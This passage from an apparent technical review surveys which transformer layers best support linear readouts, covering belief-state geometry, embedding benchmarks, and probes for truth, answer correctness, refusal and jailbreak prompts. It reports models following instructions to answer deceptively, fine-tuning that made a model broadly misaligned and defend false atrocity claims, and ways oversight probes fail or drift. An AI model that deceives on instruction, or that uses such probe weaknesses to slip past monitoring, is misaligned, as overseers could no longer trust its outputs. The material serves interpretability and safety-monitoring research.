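The failure may also be specific to linear readouts. A nonlinear readout could still distinguish the inputs from the final hidden state, as the injectivity theorem would lead us to expect. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear representation that training produced. Their processes had at most five hidden states and a vocabulary of at most three tokens, while a language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and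 far more possible beliefs than dimensions.

### Belief states in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran the test on six open models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. They filled the prompt with 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model, written as letters such as F, Q and V, so that each model had to infer the pattern from the prompt, without training on the process. Predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. They fitted linear probes to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested them on the other 4,000.

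Across 40 processes, the best layer's probe reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The fit was high from the early to middle layers onward and did not drop in the last layers as it did for RRXOR. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more about the beliefs than a regression on the true next-token probabilities could. The models therefore represented distinctions that predicting the next token did not require. In Mess3, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are equivalent, the probes recovered no more than the regression, as expected.

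We can only guess why the large models kept distinctions that the small ones lost. The small models may have lost them because gradient descent had adapted those models to a single process, for which the distinctions were useless at the last layer. Lack of room does not explain the loss, since the small models had 64 dimensions for five probabilities. The large models had probably never seen these processes, so training had no chance to remove the distinctions. If this explanation is right, the last layer may lose more on the kinds of text that dominate pretraining than on unfamiliar material.

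Balcells and colleagues also trained a linear correction at each layer to predict the process's true next-token probabilities. For most combinations of model and process, the correction predicted these probabilities better than the model's own output did, so the hidden states contained predictive information that the output did not fully reflect. The comparison favours the corrections because they were trained on the true probabilities. High R² values also call for some caution, because regression can find apparent structure in high-dimensional hidden states, especially when the target has only a few dimensions.

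Evidence from ordinary text hints at the same pattern as RRXOR. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) compared how well different vectors from a language model retrieve the tokens that follow. The final hidden state was best for the very next token. For tokens two and three places ahead, a vector built from attention values, which attention sums across positions, scored roughly 10 to 15 points higher than the final hidden state on a 100-point ranking measure.

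### The generalization ridge

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, estimated how much information the last token's hidden state at each layer contains about the correct next token. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks including family relations, commonsense questions and artificial arithmetic. In most cases the estimate rose through the lower and middle layers, peaked shortly before the last few layers, then fell. They call the peak the generalization ridge and interpret it as the depth at which the model's features transfer best to new data.

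Their estimator compares examples in pairs. It scales each hidden state u to length 1 and computes a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and shrinks with distance:

G_ij = exp(−‖u_i − u_j‖² / 2)

After dividing the matrix G by its trace, so that its eigenvalues sum to one, the estimator calculates an entropy from those eigenvalues:

H(G) = −tr(G log G)

The same steps turn the embeddings of the correct tokens into a second matrix. With G_Z for the hidden states and G_Y for the correct tokens, the estimated information is

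I = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) − H(G_Z ∘ G_Y)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, again followed by division by the trace. The estimate is high when examples with similar hidden states also have similar answers.

In the arithmetic task, the model reads nine numbers that increase by a fixed step and wrap around at a modulus, each paired with a random number that it should ignore, and predicts the tenth. Training used a modulus of 13, and the out-of-distribution test used others from 5 to 25. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, Chang and colleagues report these results when the model stops at a given layer and predicts from there:

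| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The peak at layer 10, or 83 percent relative depth, lies in the upper-intermediate range. The data processing inequality applies to all positions together, so it allows a rise at the last position as attention brings in information from the others. It would also allow a fall there, but the fall at layer 12 cannot be a fall in mutual information. If the 13 answers are equally likely, Fano's inequality implies that layer 12, which yields the right answer 93 percent of the time, must hold at least 3.1 bits of information about it, yet the estimate for that layer is 0.019.

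The estimator measures how the hidden states are arranged, and crowding lowers its value. If every pair among 100 hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so that they all pointed in nearly the same direction, the estimate could not exceed about 0.1. A linear readout could still separate them perfectly by using the small differences. Such crowding in the last layer would produce the drop in the table without any loss of information about the answer.

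The accuracies don't depend on the estimator, and they show a trade-off. From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy rises by 40 points on the familiar modulus, 13, and falls by 7 on the others. But this is a weaker test of generalization than it looks, because the model can solve just under half of the out-of-distribution problems by copying the answer from earlier in the prompt. Copying works when the sequence repeats within nine numbers, which happens with small moduli and with larger ones that share a factor with the step. It never works with 13, which is prime. Copying would explain why layer 8 gets 35 percent of the unfamiliar problems right but almost none of the familiar ones. If the model is copying at layer 8, the last layers may be replacing a copying rule with arithmetic modulo 13. That would be specialisation, but not memorisation of individual examples.

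Chang and colleagues also froze the model and trained only one multiplier per layer, which scales what that layer adds to the residual stream. Training the multipliers on out-of-distribution data gave the final layers less weight than training them on in-distribution data. GPT-2's accuracy rose from 39 to 65 percent on the unfamiliar moduli but fell from 100 to 72 percent on the familiar one. This is stronger evidence than the information curve for the claim that late layers can override computations that are useful on other data, although the multipliers had to be trained on the new data.

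The layer where the information estimate peaks also depends on the target. Chang and colleagues had two models summarise news articles and measured information about the whole reference summary instead of the next token. The estimate peaked in early to intermediate layers.

### Intermediate layers as text embeddings

The most cited evidence for premise 3 concerns text embeddings, single vectors that represent a whole text so that software can classify it or compare it with other texts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten tasks involved classification, nine sentence similarity, six clustering, four reranking of search results and three judgements about pairs of texts.

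The models ranged from tens of millions to billions of parameters. They included Pythia and Llama 3, which generate text from left to right; BERT, an encoder that reads in both directions and learns by filling in masked words; Mamba, which uses a recurrent design instead of attention; and LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted to produce embeddings. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

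The group's earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), gives averages for three models, all towards the bottom of that range. Choosing the best layer raised the average score from 64.7 to 66.8 for LLM2Vec 8B, from 49.8 to 53.3 for Pythia 410M and from 46.9 to 50.9 for Mamba 130M.

These comparisons choose the best layer after seeing the scores, which favours the intermediate layers because there are more of them. In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the last layer was not the best on 96.6 percent of tasks. If all the layers were equally good and chance decided which scored highest, that figure would still be about 96 percent. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than how often it occurs, although choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the size too.

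To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its vectors. They put N hidden states in the rows of a matrix Z, form K = ZZᵀ, which contains all the pairwise dot products, and compute the matrix-based entropy

S_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) · log Σ (λ_i / tr K)^α

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of K and tr K is their sum. In the limit of α = 1, which they use by default, this becomes the ordinary entropy −Σ p_i log p_i with p_i = λ_i / tr K. If all the vectors lie along one line, the entropy is 0. If they spread equally over k perpendicular directions, it is log k. Applied to the tokens of one text, the measure is called prompt entropy. Applied to the average vectors of many texts, it becomes dataset entropy.

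In Pythia, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepens during training and is more pronounced in larger models. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, while Mamba's varies less across layers than Pythia's. Repeating tokens in the prompt lowers entropy mostly in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues take as a sign that these layers filter out redundancy. They believe the middle layers best balance keeping useful features and removing noise.

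### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Skean and colleagues call the mid-depth dip an information bottleneck. In their account, the middle layers compress the text and often have the best features. The argument against the last layer instead uses "bottleneck" to mean a loss of information at the top, which makes the features there worse.

In the original theory, a bottleneck preserves information about one variable at the expense of others. This could reconcile the two uses if the middle layers discard detail but keep meaning, and the last layers then discard meaning that the next token does not need. The entropy curves do not show the second step. Pythia's prompt entropy is lowest in the middle layers and higher again near the top, so by this measure the last layer is less compressed than the middle layers that the argument is used to recommend. *The Generalization Ridge*, by contrast, describes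 the final layers as the ones that compress.

Prompt entropy is also a poor measure of lost information because, unlike mutual information, it changes when individual vectors are rescaled. For example, 100 perpendicular token vectors of length 1 have an entropy of log 100, or about 4.6. If one vector grows to a length of 100, the entropy falls to about 0.1, although the other 99 have not changed. This may be relevant to real models because Chang and colleagues cite work that links the mid-depth dip to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content.

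Later results also weaken the link between the dip and good features. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on several kinds of MTEB task rose from early to middle layers, fell over an intermediate stretch and recovered near the top. Information about the specific words in the text was hardest to recover in the middle, but the scores did not show that the features captured meaning better there. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last.

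Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested whether they could use geometry to choose a layer without labelled data. Choosing by entropy scored 0.29 points lower than always using the last layer. Choosing by effective rank, a related measure of how many directions the vectors of different texts occupy, scored 0.45 points higher. A layer can have both low entropy within a text and high rank across texts. Both would suit an embedding, because tokens from the same text would have similar vectors while different texts would have distinct ones.

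### The effect of the readout

Batra and colleagues studied 25 models with 66 to 581 million parameters on 13 datasets. In their main comparison, which was limited to encoders, the best layer chosen in hindsight scored an average of 3.0 points higher than the last layer. The last layer was the best in 23.5 percent of cases. Their selection rule, which uses no labels and combines several geometric measures with a mild preference for layers around 80 percent depth, gained 1.2 points.

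The best layer depended heavily on how the readout combined token positions. When the readout averaged the hidden states of all tokens, the best layer fell in the first third of the model in 61 percent of runs. When it used only the hidden state of a special token that summarizes the text, the best layer came late in 67 percent of runs. This is probably because an average can use evidence from individual words directly, while a single position contains that evidence only after attention has collected it there. A standard reward head reads only the last token, so embedding results based on averages may point to layers that are too low for it.

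Studies that take embeddings from the last token of text-generating models find that some layers near the top work better than the last layer. *ReverseEOL* (2026) obtained embeddings from Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B without further training, by prompting the models to condense the text. On sentence similarity, the last layer consistently scored below the best layer. The second-to-last layer was at or near the best in most settings, and for Llama 2 the researchers followed earlier work in using layer 27 of 32. Taking embeddings at 60 or 70 percent depth would have missed the best layer in most of these cases.

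Other results favour the upper-intermediate layers. *LLM-based Embeddings* averaged attention values over different ranges of layers in Llama 2 and scored them on 14 MTEB tasks. The average score was 51.8 for layers between 50 and 85 percent depth, 50.1 for all layers, and 42.1 for layers between 20 and 50 percent depth. The comparison does not include the last layer on its own. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies, found that intermediate layers generally predict brain activity best, with exceptions.

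The largest replication suggests that the best place to read features depends on more than depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. They probed each layer's output and the intermediate results inside it, such as the outputs of the normalisation and attention steps. For language models, the best single location to use for every task was the normalised vector entering the feed-forward step at 60 percent depth. It captured 86 percent of the gain available from choosing the best location for each task in hindsight. These probes averaged over tokens too, so the 60 percent figure may not carry over to a last-token readout.

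### Vision and protein models

If next-token training weakens the last layer's features, models trained on other objectives should not have this weakness. Skean and colleagues tested this by measuring the ImageNet classification accuracy of five vision transformers at each layer. In the four that do not predict images piece by piece (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy increased all the way to the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, which predicts the next image patch much as a language model predicts the next token, accuracy peaked at intermediate depth. They concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece from the preceding ones, drives the effect. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) lists more autoregressive image and video models with strong intermediate layers, but it also lists models trained on a different objective,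 colouring black-and-white images.

Odonnat and colleagues complicate this conclusion with a study that probed 15 vision models on 18 datasets. Other locations in the network gave better results than the last layer's output in ViT and DINOv2 as well, by up to 10 points. Among models with 307 million parameters, the average gain from using the best location was 4.4 points for ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 1.8 for AIMv2, a successor to AIM that is also autoregressive. If autoregression were the main cause of weak last-layer features, we would expect AIMv2 to gain the most.

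Part of the gain came from changing where in a layer the probe read. Probing the activations inside the last layer's feed-forward step recovered 42 percent of the possible gain, while probing the ordinary layer output at the best depth recovered 32 percent. The feed-forward activations also have more dimensions than the layer output, which gives a linear probe more features to use.

The gain from the best location also depended on how far the task was from the pretraining data. Across datasets, the gain correlated (0.87) with how hard the dataset was for ordinary last-layer probes. Heavier image corruption increased the gain and moved the best depth toward earlier layers. ImageNet resembles the data many vision models are trained on, so it may have been too easy a test to reveal a weak last layer. For language models, this suggests checking a layer on data unlike the data used to select it.

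Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences roughly as other language models learn from text. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) fitted probes to every layer of 13 such models for 15 tasks, and the last layer rarely gave the best result. For tasks about individual amino acids, however, performance improved steadily through almost all layers. The study attributes this to their similarity to pretraining, which in most of these models also concerns individual amino acids. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (2026) cites a related finding that ESM2, a widely used protein model, stops improving in the middle layers on tasks unrelated to protein structure.

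These results support a broader version of premise 1. The last layer seems to suit tasks that resemble the pretraining objective, whatever that objective is. The effect isn't specific to next-token training, since it also appears in ESM2, which is trained to fill in masked amino acids. Whether the last layer suits a reward model would then depend on how closely judging an answer resembles predicting the next token, which embedding benchmarks don't measure.

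### When training targets the last layer

Most of the comparisons so far use models whose last layer was not trained for the task being tested. Reward models are different because developers usually fine-tune them with a loss computed from the last layer's output. Models trained to produce embeddings are the closest parallel to reward models in this literature.

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) compared layers in three embedding models on searches through images of documents. In jina-embeddings-v4, the last layer beat every intermediate one by more than 2.5 points. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, scores on the full set of 24 tasks varied by less than 0.8 points from layer 4 to layer 28, with layer 20 scoring 80.16 and the last layer 80.10. On a smaller benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version did best at layer 28 of 36. Only the vectors for individual tokens came from different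 layers in this experiment. The summary vector always came from the last layer, which narrows the differences.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality*, scores for embedding models rose sharply near the last layer. Batra and colleagues found that sentence encoders trained to place similar texts close together have their best features at the last layer when the readout uses a single summary token or the last token. When the readout averaged over tokens, the best layer in the same encoders was an early one. In *Does Representation Matter?*, LLM2Vec, which was also adapted for embeddings, still gained 2.1 points from choosing the best layer in hindsight, the smallest gain of the three models.

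## At what depth probes find truth, correctness and harmful intent

Researchers have probed layer by layer for the three signals that matter most for overseeing a language model: whether a statement is true, whether the model is about to answer wrongly, and whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Embedding scores reveal little about these signals. If premise 3 holds, they should be easiest to read at 50 to 90 percent relative depth. Some are, but others are easiest to read in lower layers or at the very top, and in most of these studies probes on the last layer do nearly as well as probes on the best one.

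### Truth probes that peak in the middle

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judge factual statements as true or false. They told the models to be honest, to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or simply to answer. Llama mostly followed the deceptive instruction, and its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97 to 10 percent. The researchers fitted linear probes at every layer to the hidden state just before the answer and tested them on topics left out of training. Under all three instructions, probe accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma.

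These peaks, at 44 and 50 percent relative depth, are at or below the lower edge of the upper-intermediate range. The signal persisted in later layers. In a two-dimensional projection of Llama's hidden states for statements about cities, true and false statements were almost linearly separable by layer 14 and still formed distinct clusters at layer 32.

It is unclear whether these probes detect truth. They were trained to predict the answer the instruction called for, which under the deceptive instruction is the opposite of the truth. Each instruction had its own probe, and flipping the sign of the weights turns a probe for the planned lie into a probe for the truth, so high accuracy can't show which of the two the layer represents. Long and colleagues suggest that the model retains the fact and that later layers switch the output token, but they note that their probes cannot establish this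 causally.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all with weights rounded to 4 bits. The models read a question followed by a correct or incorrect answer from a benchmark, and the probes used the hidden state at the answer's last token. Scores are given as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

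On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate plausible human errors, the linear probe reached 0.914 at layer 13 of 32 in Llama, 0.904 at layer 16 of 32 in Mistral and 0.915 at layer 19 of 28 in Qwen. A nonlinear probe, which was a small network, gave similar results, peaking at 0.914 at layer 14 in Llama. Across the three natural-language benchmarks, the nonlinear probe's best layer was at 44 to 56 percent depth in Llama and Mistral and at 68 to 89 percent in Qwen, so only Qwen clearly fits the upper-intermediate range.

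Aiersilan describes probe scores as usually rising through the layers, levelling off, and then showing "a small decay" near the output. On HaluEval-QA, a set of questions with supporting passages, Llama's score stayed at about 0.998 from roughly layer 12 to layer 24. On a synthetic set of simple facts, Llama's best linear probe was at the last layer, with an AUROC of 1.00. Each test set had only about 80 examples, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, and small differences between layers mean little.

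### Harmful prompts and entropy

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of jailbreak attempts, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They trained no probe. Instead, they applied the logit lens at eight depths of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B and computed the entropy of the resulting next-token distribution at each position of the prompt. They then summarised the sequence of entropies in several ways. Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions and measures how consistently entropy rises or falls along the prompt. Mean entropy ignores the order of the tokens. The following AUROCs are averages over six pairings of harmful and benign prompt sets:

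| Feature | Model | About 25% depth | About 55% | About 69% | About 82% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Llama | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Monotonicity | Qwen | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Monotonicity | Gemma | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Kendall's τ | Llama | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Kendall's τ | Qwen | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
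| Kendall's τ | Gemma | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Mean entropy | Llama | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mean entropy | Qwen | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Mean entropy | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated between 50 and 85 percent depth and degrades sharply at the last layer. Gemma's results support this best. Its Kendall's τ falls from 0.83 to 0.55, and to 0.46 in the paper's main results, which fix one direction per model. The drop in Llama is moderate, and in Qwen monotonicity barely changes. In both Llama and Qwen, monotonicity is almost as informative at a quarter of the depth as at its peak, so it gives little reason to prefer the upper-intermediate layers to lower ones.

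Mean entropy shows the opposite pattern. In Llama and Qwen it works best at the last layer, where it beats Kendall's τ from any depth. Mean entropy at the last layer performs only about 0.03 worse than the best monotonicity score.

None of these features necessarily measures harmful intent. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the benign prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste", average monotonicity scores at about 69 percent depth fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma, which is below chance. They interpret the signal as a response to how prompts are built. The highest entropy anywhere in the prompt may not measure intent either, since in Llama it already scored 0.93 at the lowest layer tested, where the model has done almost no processing. Prompt length could explain this score, because a longer prompt has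 more chances to contain a high value. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy, and they leave comparisons with detectors based on length, wording or topic to future work.

### Signals that stay strong to the top

Some truth probes improve with depth. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic probe at every layer of six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The probes distinguished truthful from untruthful prompts built from TruthfulQA and CounterFact, a set of true facts and false alternatives. Accuracy increased with depth in all six models and often exceeded 90 percent in the middle to late layers.

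Aiersilan also tested Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, so neither the model nor the source of the questions explains why one curve rises with depth and the other peaks in the middle. The token position of the probe might explain it. Hong and colleagues' prompt templates end with a request for an answer, while Aiersilan probes the end of a completed answer. Just before an answer, the truth of the preceding information can affect the next token, so representing it in the last layer can help predict that token.

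Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives the clearest example of a signal that peaks at the last layer. Kazei asked Qwen3 1.7B 784 factual questions, sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and probed the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. Many questions concerned events after the model's training cutoff, and the model refused only questions of this kind. Kazei also trained classifiers without access to the hidden states, using features such as the question's words, length, year, subject and expected difficulty:

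| What the classifier predicts | Best layer of 28 | Layers within one standard deviation of the best | Accuracy of the best probe | Best accuracy without hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 18 | 10–28 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 18 | 9–28 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| Correct or not, obscure facts before the cutoff | 7 | 1–28 | 80.5% | 83.0% |
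| Refusal or wrong answer, all questions | 28 | 16–28 | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 28 | 20–28 | 87.0% | 77.4% |

For correctness, the layer that scores highest is in the lower or middle part of the network, but the last layer is within one standard deviation of it in every case. Using the hidden states adds at most 3 points over predicting from the question alone, which is less than the variation between test folds. For refusals, the last layer is best and adds 7 to 10 points.

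The wording of the refusals explains why. Kazei multiplied the refusal probe's direction by the output matrix to score each token, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The model's refusals almost always open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Predicting a refusal is therefore largely a matter of predicting the next token, and premise 1 implies that the last layer should be a good place to do that. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best refusal probe was also at the last layer, but it beat the question-only classifiers by only 2 points. In Gemma 2 2B, the best probe was at layer 19 of 26 and beat them by 16 points.

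The correctness signal is stronger in some models than in others. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probes for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3 1.7B. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3 4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 6 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama 3's post-training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly. If so, whether a probe can predict errors at all may depend more on the model's training than on the choice of layer.

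The contrast between refusal and correctness in Qwen also depends on the labels. Qwen3 1.7B graded its own answers in the main analysis. With labels from a stricter grader that could search the web, the refusal probe's advantage over a classifier based on the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's advantage rose from 6.0 to 9.8.

### Recalled and computed truths

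The best depth for a truth probe depends partly on what the model must do to determine whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on nine kinds of statement. The simplest state a fact, such as that Paris is in France. Others negate a fact, join two facts or state how many cities in a list are in a given country. The arithmetic statements are equations with one, two or three operations.

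The probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. For equations such as 37 + 15 = 52, the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12, and the probes kept improving into the late layers. Probes could also read the truth of counting statements about five or six cities only in later layers, even though these statements rely on the same geographical facts as the simple ones. With only two cities, the signal appeared early. The model can check such a statement as two separate facts, without counting.

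The structure of a transformer may explain this pattern. Layers run one after another, so a calculation that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. To check (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 step by step, the model must compute 52, then 48, and then compare that result with the number in the statement. A probe on a layer before the comparison cannot read its outcome unless a shortcut reveals the answer. For a familiar fact, by contrast, an early layer can look up a stored association, such as the one between a city and its country.

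Some truths are hard for probes to read at any layer. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether equations with three operations were correct, the probe at layer 25 reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The model may be unable to complete the calculation in one pass, in which case no choice of layer would help. Or it may represent the result nonlinearly or at another position, which these probes could not detect.

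Results from simple true and false statements may therefore not carry over to reward models. Judging a mathematical solution is probably more like checking an equation than recalling a capital city, so the best layer may be deeper than most truth-probe studies indicate. Written working could reduce this difference, because the model can read intermediate results from the text.

### Surface features at early layers

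Probes on early layers can score very well without detecting truth. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment, probes trained on simple affirmative facts at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated facts, meaning they separated true from false statements almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. These probes probably detected whether the city and country in a statement belong together. This works for "Paris is in France" but fails for "Paris is not in France", which contains a matching pair and is false. Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated statements.

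Poulis and colleagues traced the change using two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements regardless of negation, while a reversing direction flips when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had earlier analysed only layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace. The results across all layers suggest that this subspace is a stage in the processing rather than a general property of how models represent truth.

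In tests by Poulis and colleagues, probes at layers 4 and 20 looked equally good on simple affirmative facts but differed on another kind of statement. Even at layer 25, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five cities, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Layer 25 did encode the five-city information, but in a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned.

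The wording of the prompt also changes the probe's direction. A probe trained on recalled facts preceded by "Is the following correct?" had a direction nearly perpendicular to that of a probe trained on the statements alone. A probe can therefore fail in a new setting even if it reads from a suitable layer.

### Probe capacity and the choice of layer

Probes can also find patterns that have little to do with the model's processing. A linear probe with d weights and an intercept can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are specially arranged. Aiersilan's probes for Llama had 4,096 inputs and about 280 training examples, so they could have fitted the training data even with arbitrary labels. A held-out test can detect such memorisation, but not a probe's reliance on a surface feature that correlates with the labels in both the training and test data.

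HaluEval-QA may contain such a feature. Aiersilan measured how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention in the very first layer, and this number alone gave an AUROC of 0.94 in Llama. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. But at that depth, attention can compare only individual tokens and their positions, so the signal probably reflects matching words. A probe that scores 0.998 in a later layer might rely heavily on the same signal. The study compares its probes with other detectors that use the model, but not with a classifier given only the text. That comparison nearly eliminated the correctness signal in Kazei's experiment with Qwen.

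Control tasks address capacity more directly. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and treats any success as a product of the method. Kazei did this by shuffling the labels and concluded that margins of around 1 point are not evidence of a real signal. Some margin is expected by chance because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the score it is compared with is the best of only four classifiers. Kazei also limited capacity by reducing each hidden state to 16 dimensions before fitting the probe.

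A stronger probe can also help to show whether the last layer has lost information or only encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Aiersilan's nonlinear network scored almost the same as the linear probe at each depth, including the slight decline near the output. This is weak evidence that some information is lost there, because the network may have had too little training data to learn a more complicated readout.

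Choosing the layer with the best test score favours intermediate layers here, as it did in the embedding benchmarks. Aiersilan reports the peak of the test curve, and Nikolenko and colleagues chose 69 percent depth because it gave the best average results across their models. Because every layer is tested on the same examples, errors at different layers are correlated, and the bias is smaller than it would be if they were independent.

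A better procedure selects the layer on separate data. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) repeatedly left out one dataset of true and false statements, trained probes on the others and compared layers by their score on the dataset left out. They chose layers 30 and 56 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Layers 56 and 24 are in the upper-intermediate range, at about 70 and 67 percent depth. But the search covered middle layers, so it does not show how much worse the last layer would have been.

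### Decoding and use

Passing all these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe finds. Kazei tested this for refusal by adding the probe's direction once, to the last prompt token's hidden state after Qwen's final layer. When the added vector was about 0.9 times as long as a typical hidden state, the share of responses that opened with refusal words rose from 10 to 97 percent on questions Qwen had answered wrongly. Only 30 percent of the responses were actual refusals. In the rest, the model wrote a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then answered the question.

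Forcing the model to begin with a refusal word, without changing the hidden state, produced refusals about as often as steering along the direction did. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, and ordinary text generation determines the rest. Steering the opposite way at the greatest strength turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers.

The direction from the layer-18 correctness probe had no comparable effect. Steering along it either way produced similar results, and the few answers that changed were mostly on the same borderline questions. The probe read correctness with 82 percent accuracy, but steering with its direction did not make answers more correct. This is unsurprising if the probe mostly detects which questions are difficult, because marking a question as easy does not supply the missing fact.

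Two probes can have nearly the same accuracy but different causal effects, so a more accurate probe is not necessarily closer to what drives the output. Kazei trained one refusal probe on the final hidden state before normalisation and another on the normalised version, with accuracies of 88.9 and 89.4 percent. Adding the first probe's direction to the hidden state changed the opening word to a refusal in 41 percent of held-out cases, while adding the second's did so in 92 percent.

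Probe scores and behaviour also diverged when Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on answers in the voice of historical figures raised the scores of false beliefs from the figures' eras by only 0.05, and the model defended such beliefs in 14 percent of challenges. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs in 62 percent of challenges. Training on narrowly harmful data, which made the model misaligned more broadly, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. That model defended false claims in 56 percent of challenges, less often than the character-trained model, although its set of claims was different.

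The misalignment training also rotated the truth direction. At layer 56, probes trained before and after it had directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained new probes for each fine-tuned model. Probes from the original model showed equal or larger shifts in this case, but after a rotation of that size, a probe that was accurate before fine-tuning may not be accurate afterwards, even at the same layer.

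## Ways of combining layers

The best depth for a probe depends on the signal, the model and the token position, so a developer cannot look it up for a new task. Layer fusion makes the choice of layer less important by combining hidden states from several layers into one vector, which a readout uses in place of the final hidden state. The simplest methods learn one weight per layer. Others add hundreds of millions of parameters, and some change the mix from one token to the next.

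### Fixed weights

Peters and colleagues used a learned average in 2018 in ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers that supplied word features for other tasks. Each layer gets one learned number. Softmax turns these numbers into weights s_l, and the fused vector is

h = s_1 h(1) + … + s_L h(L)

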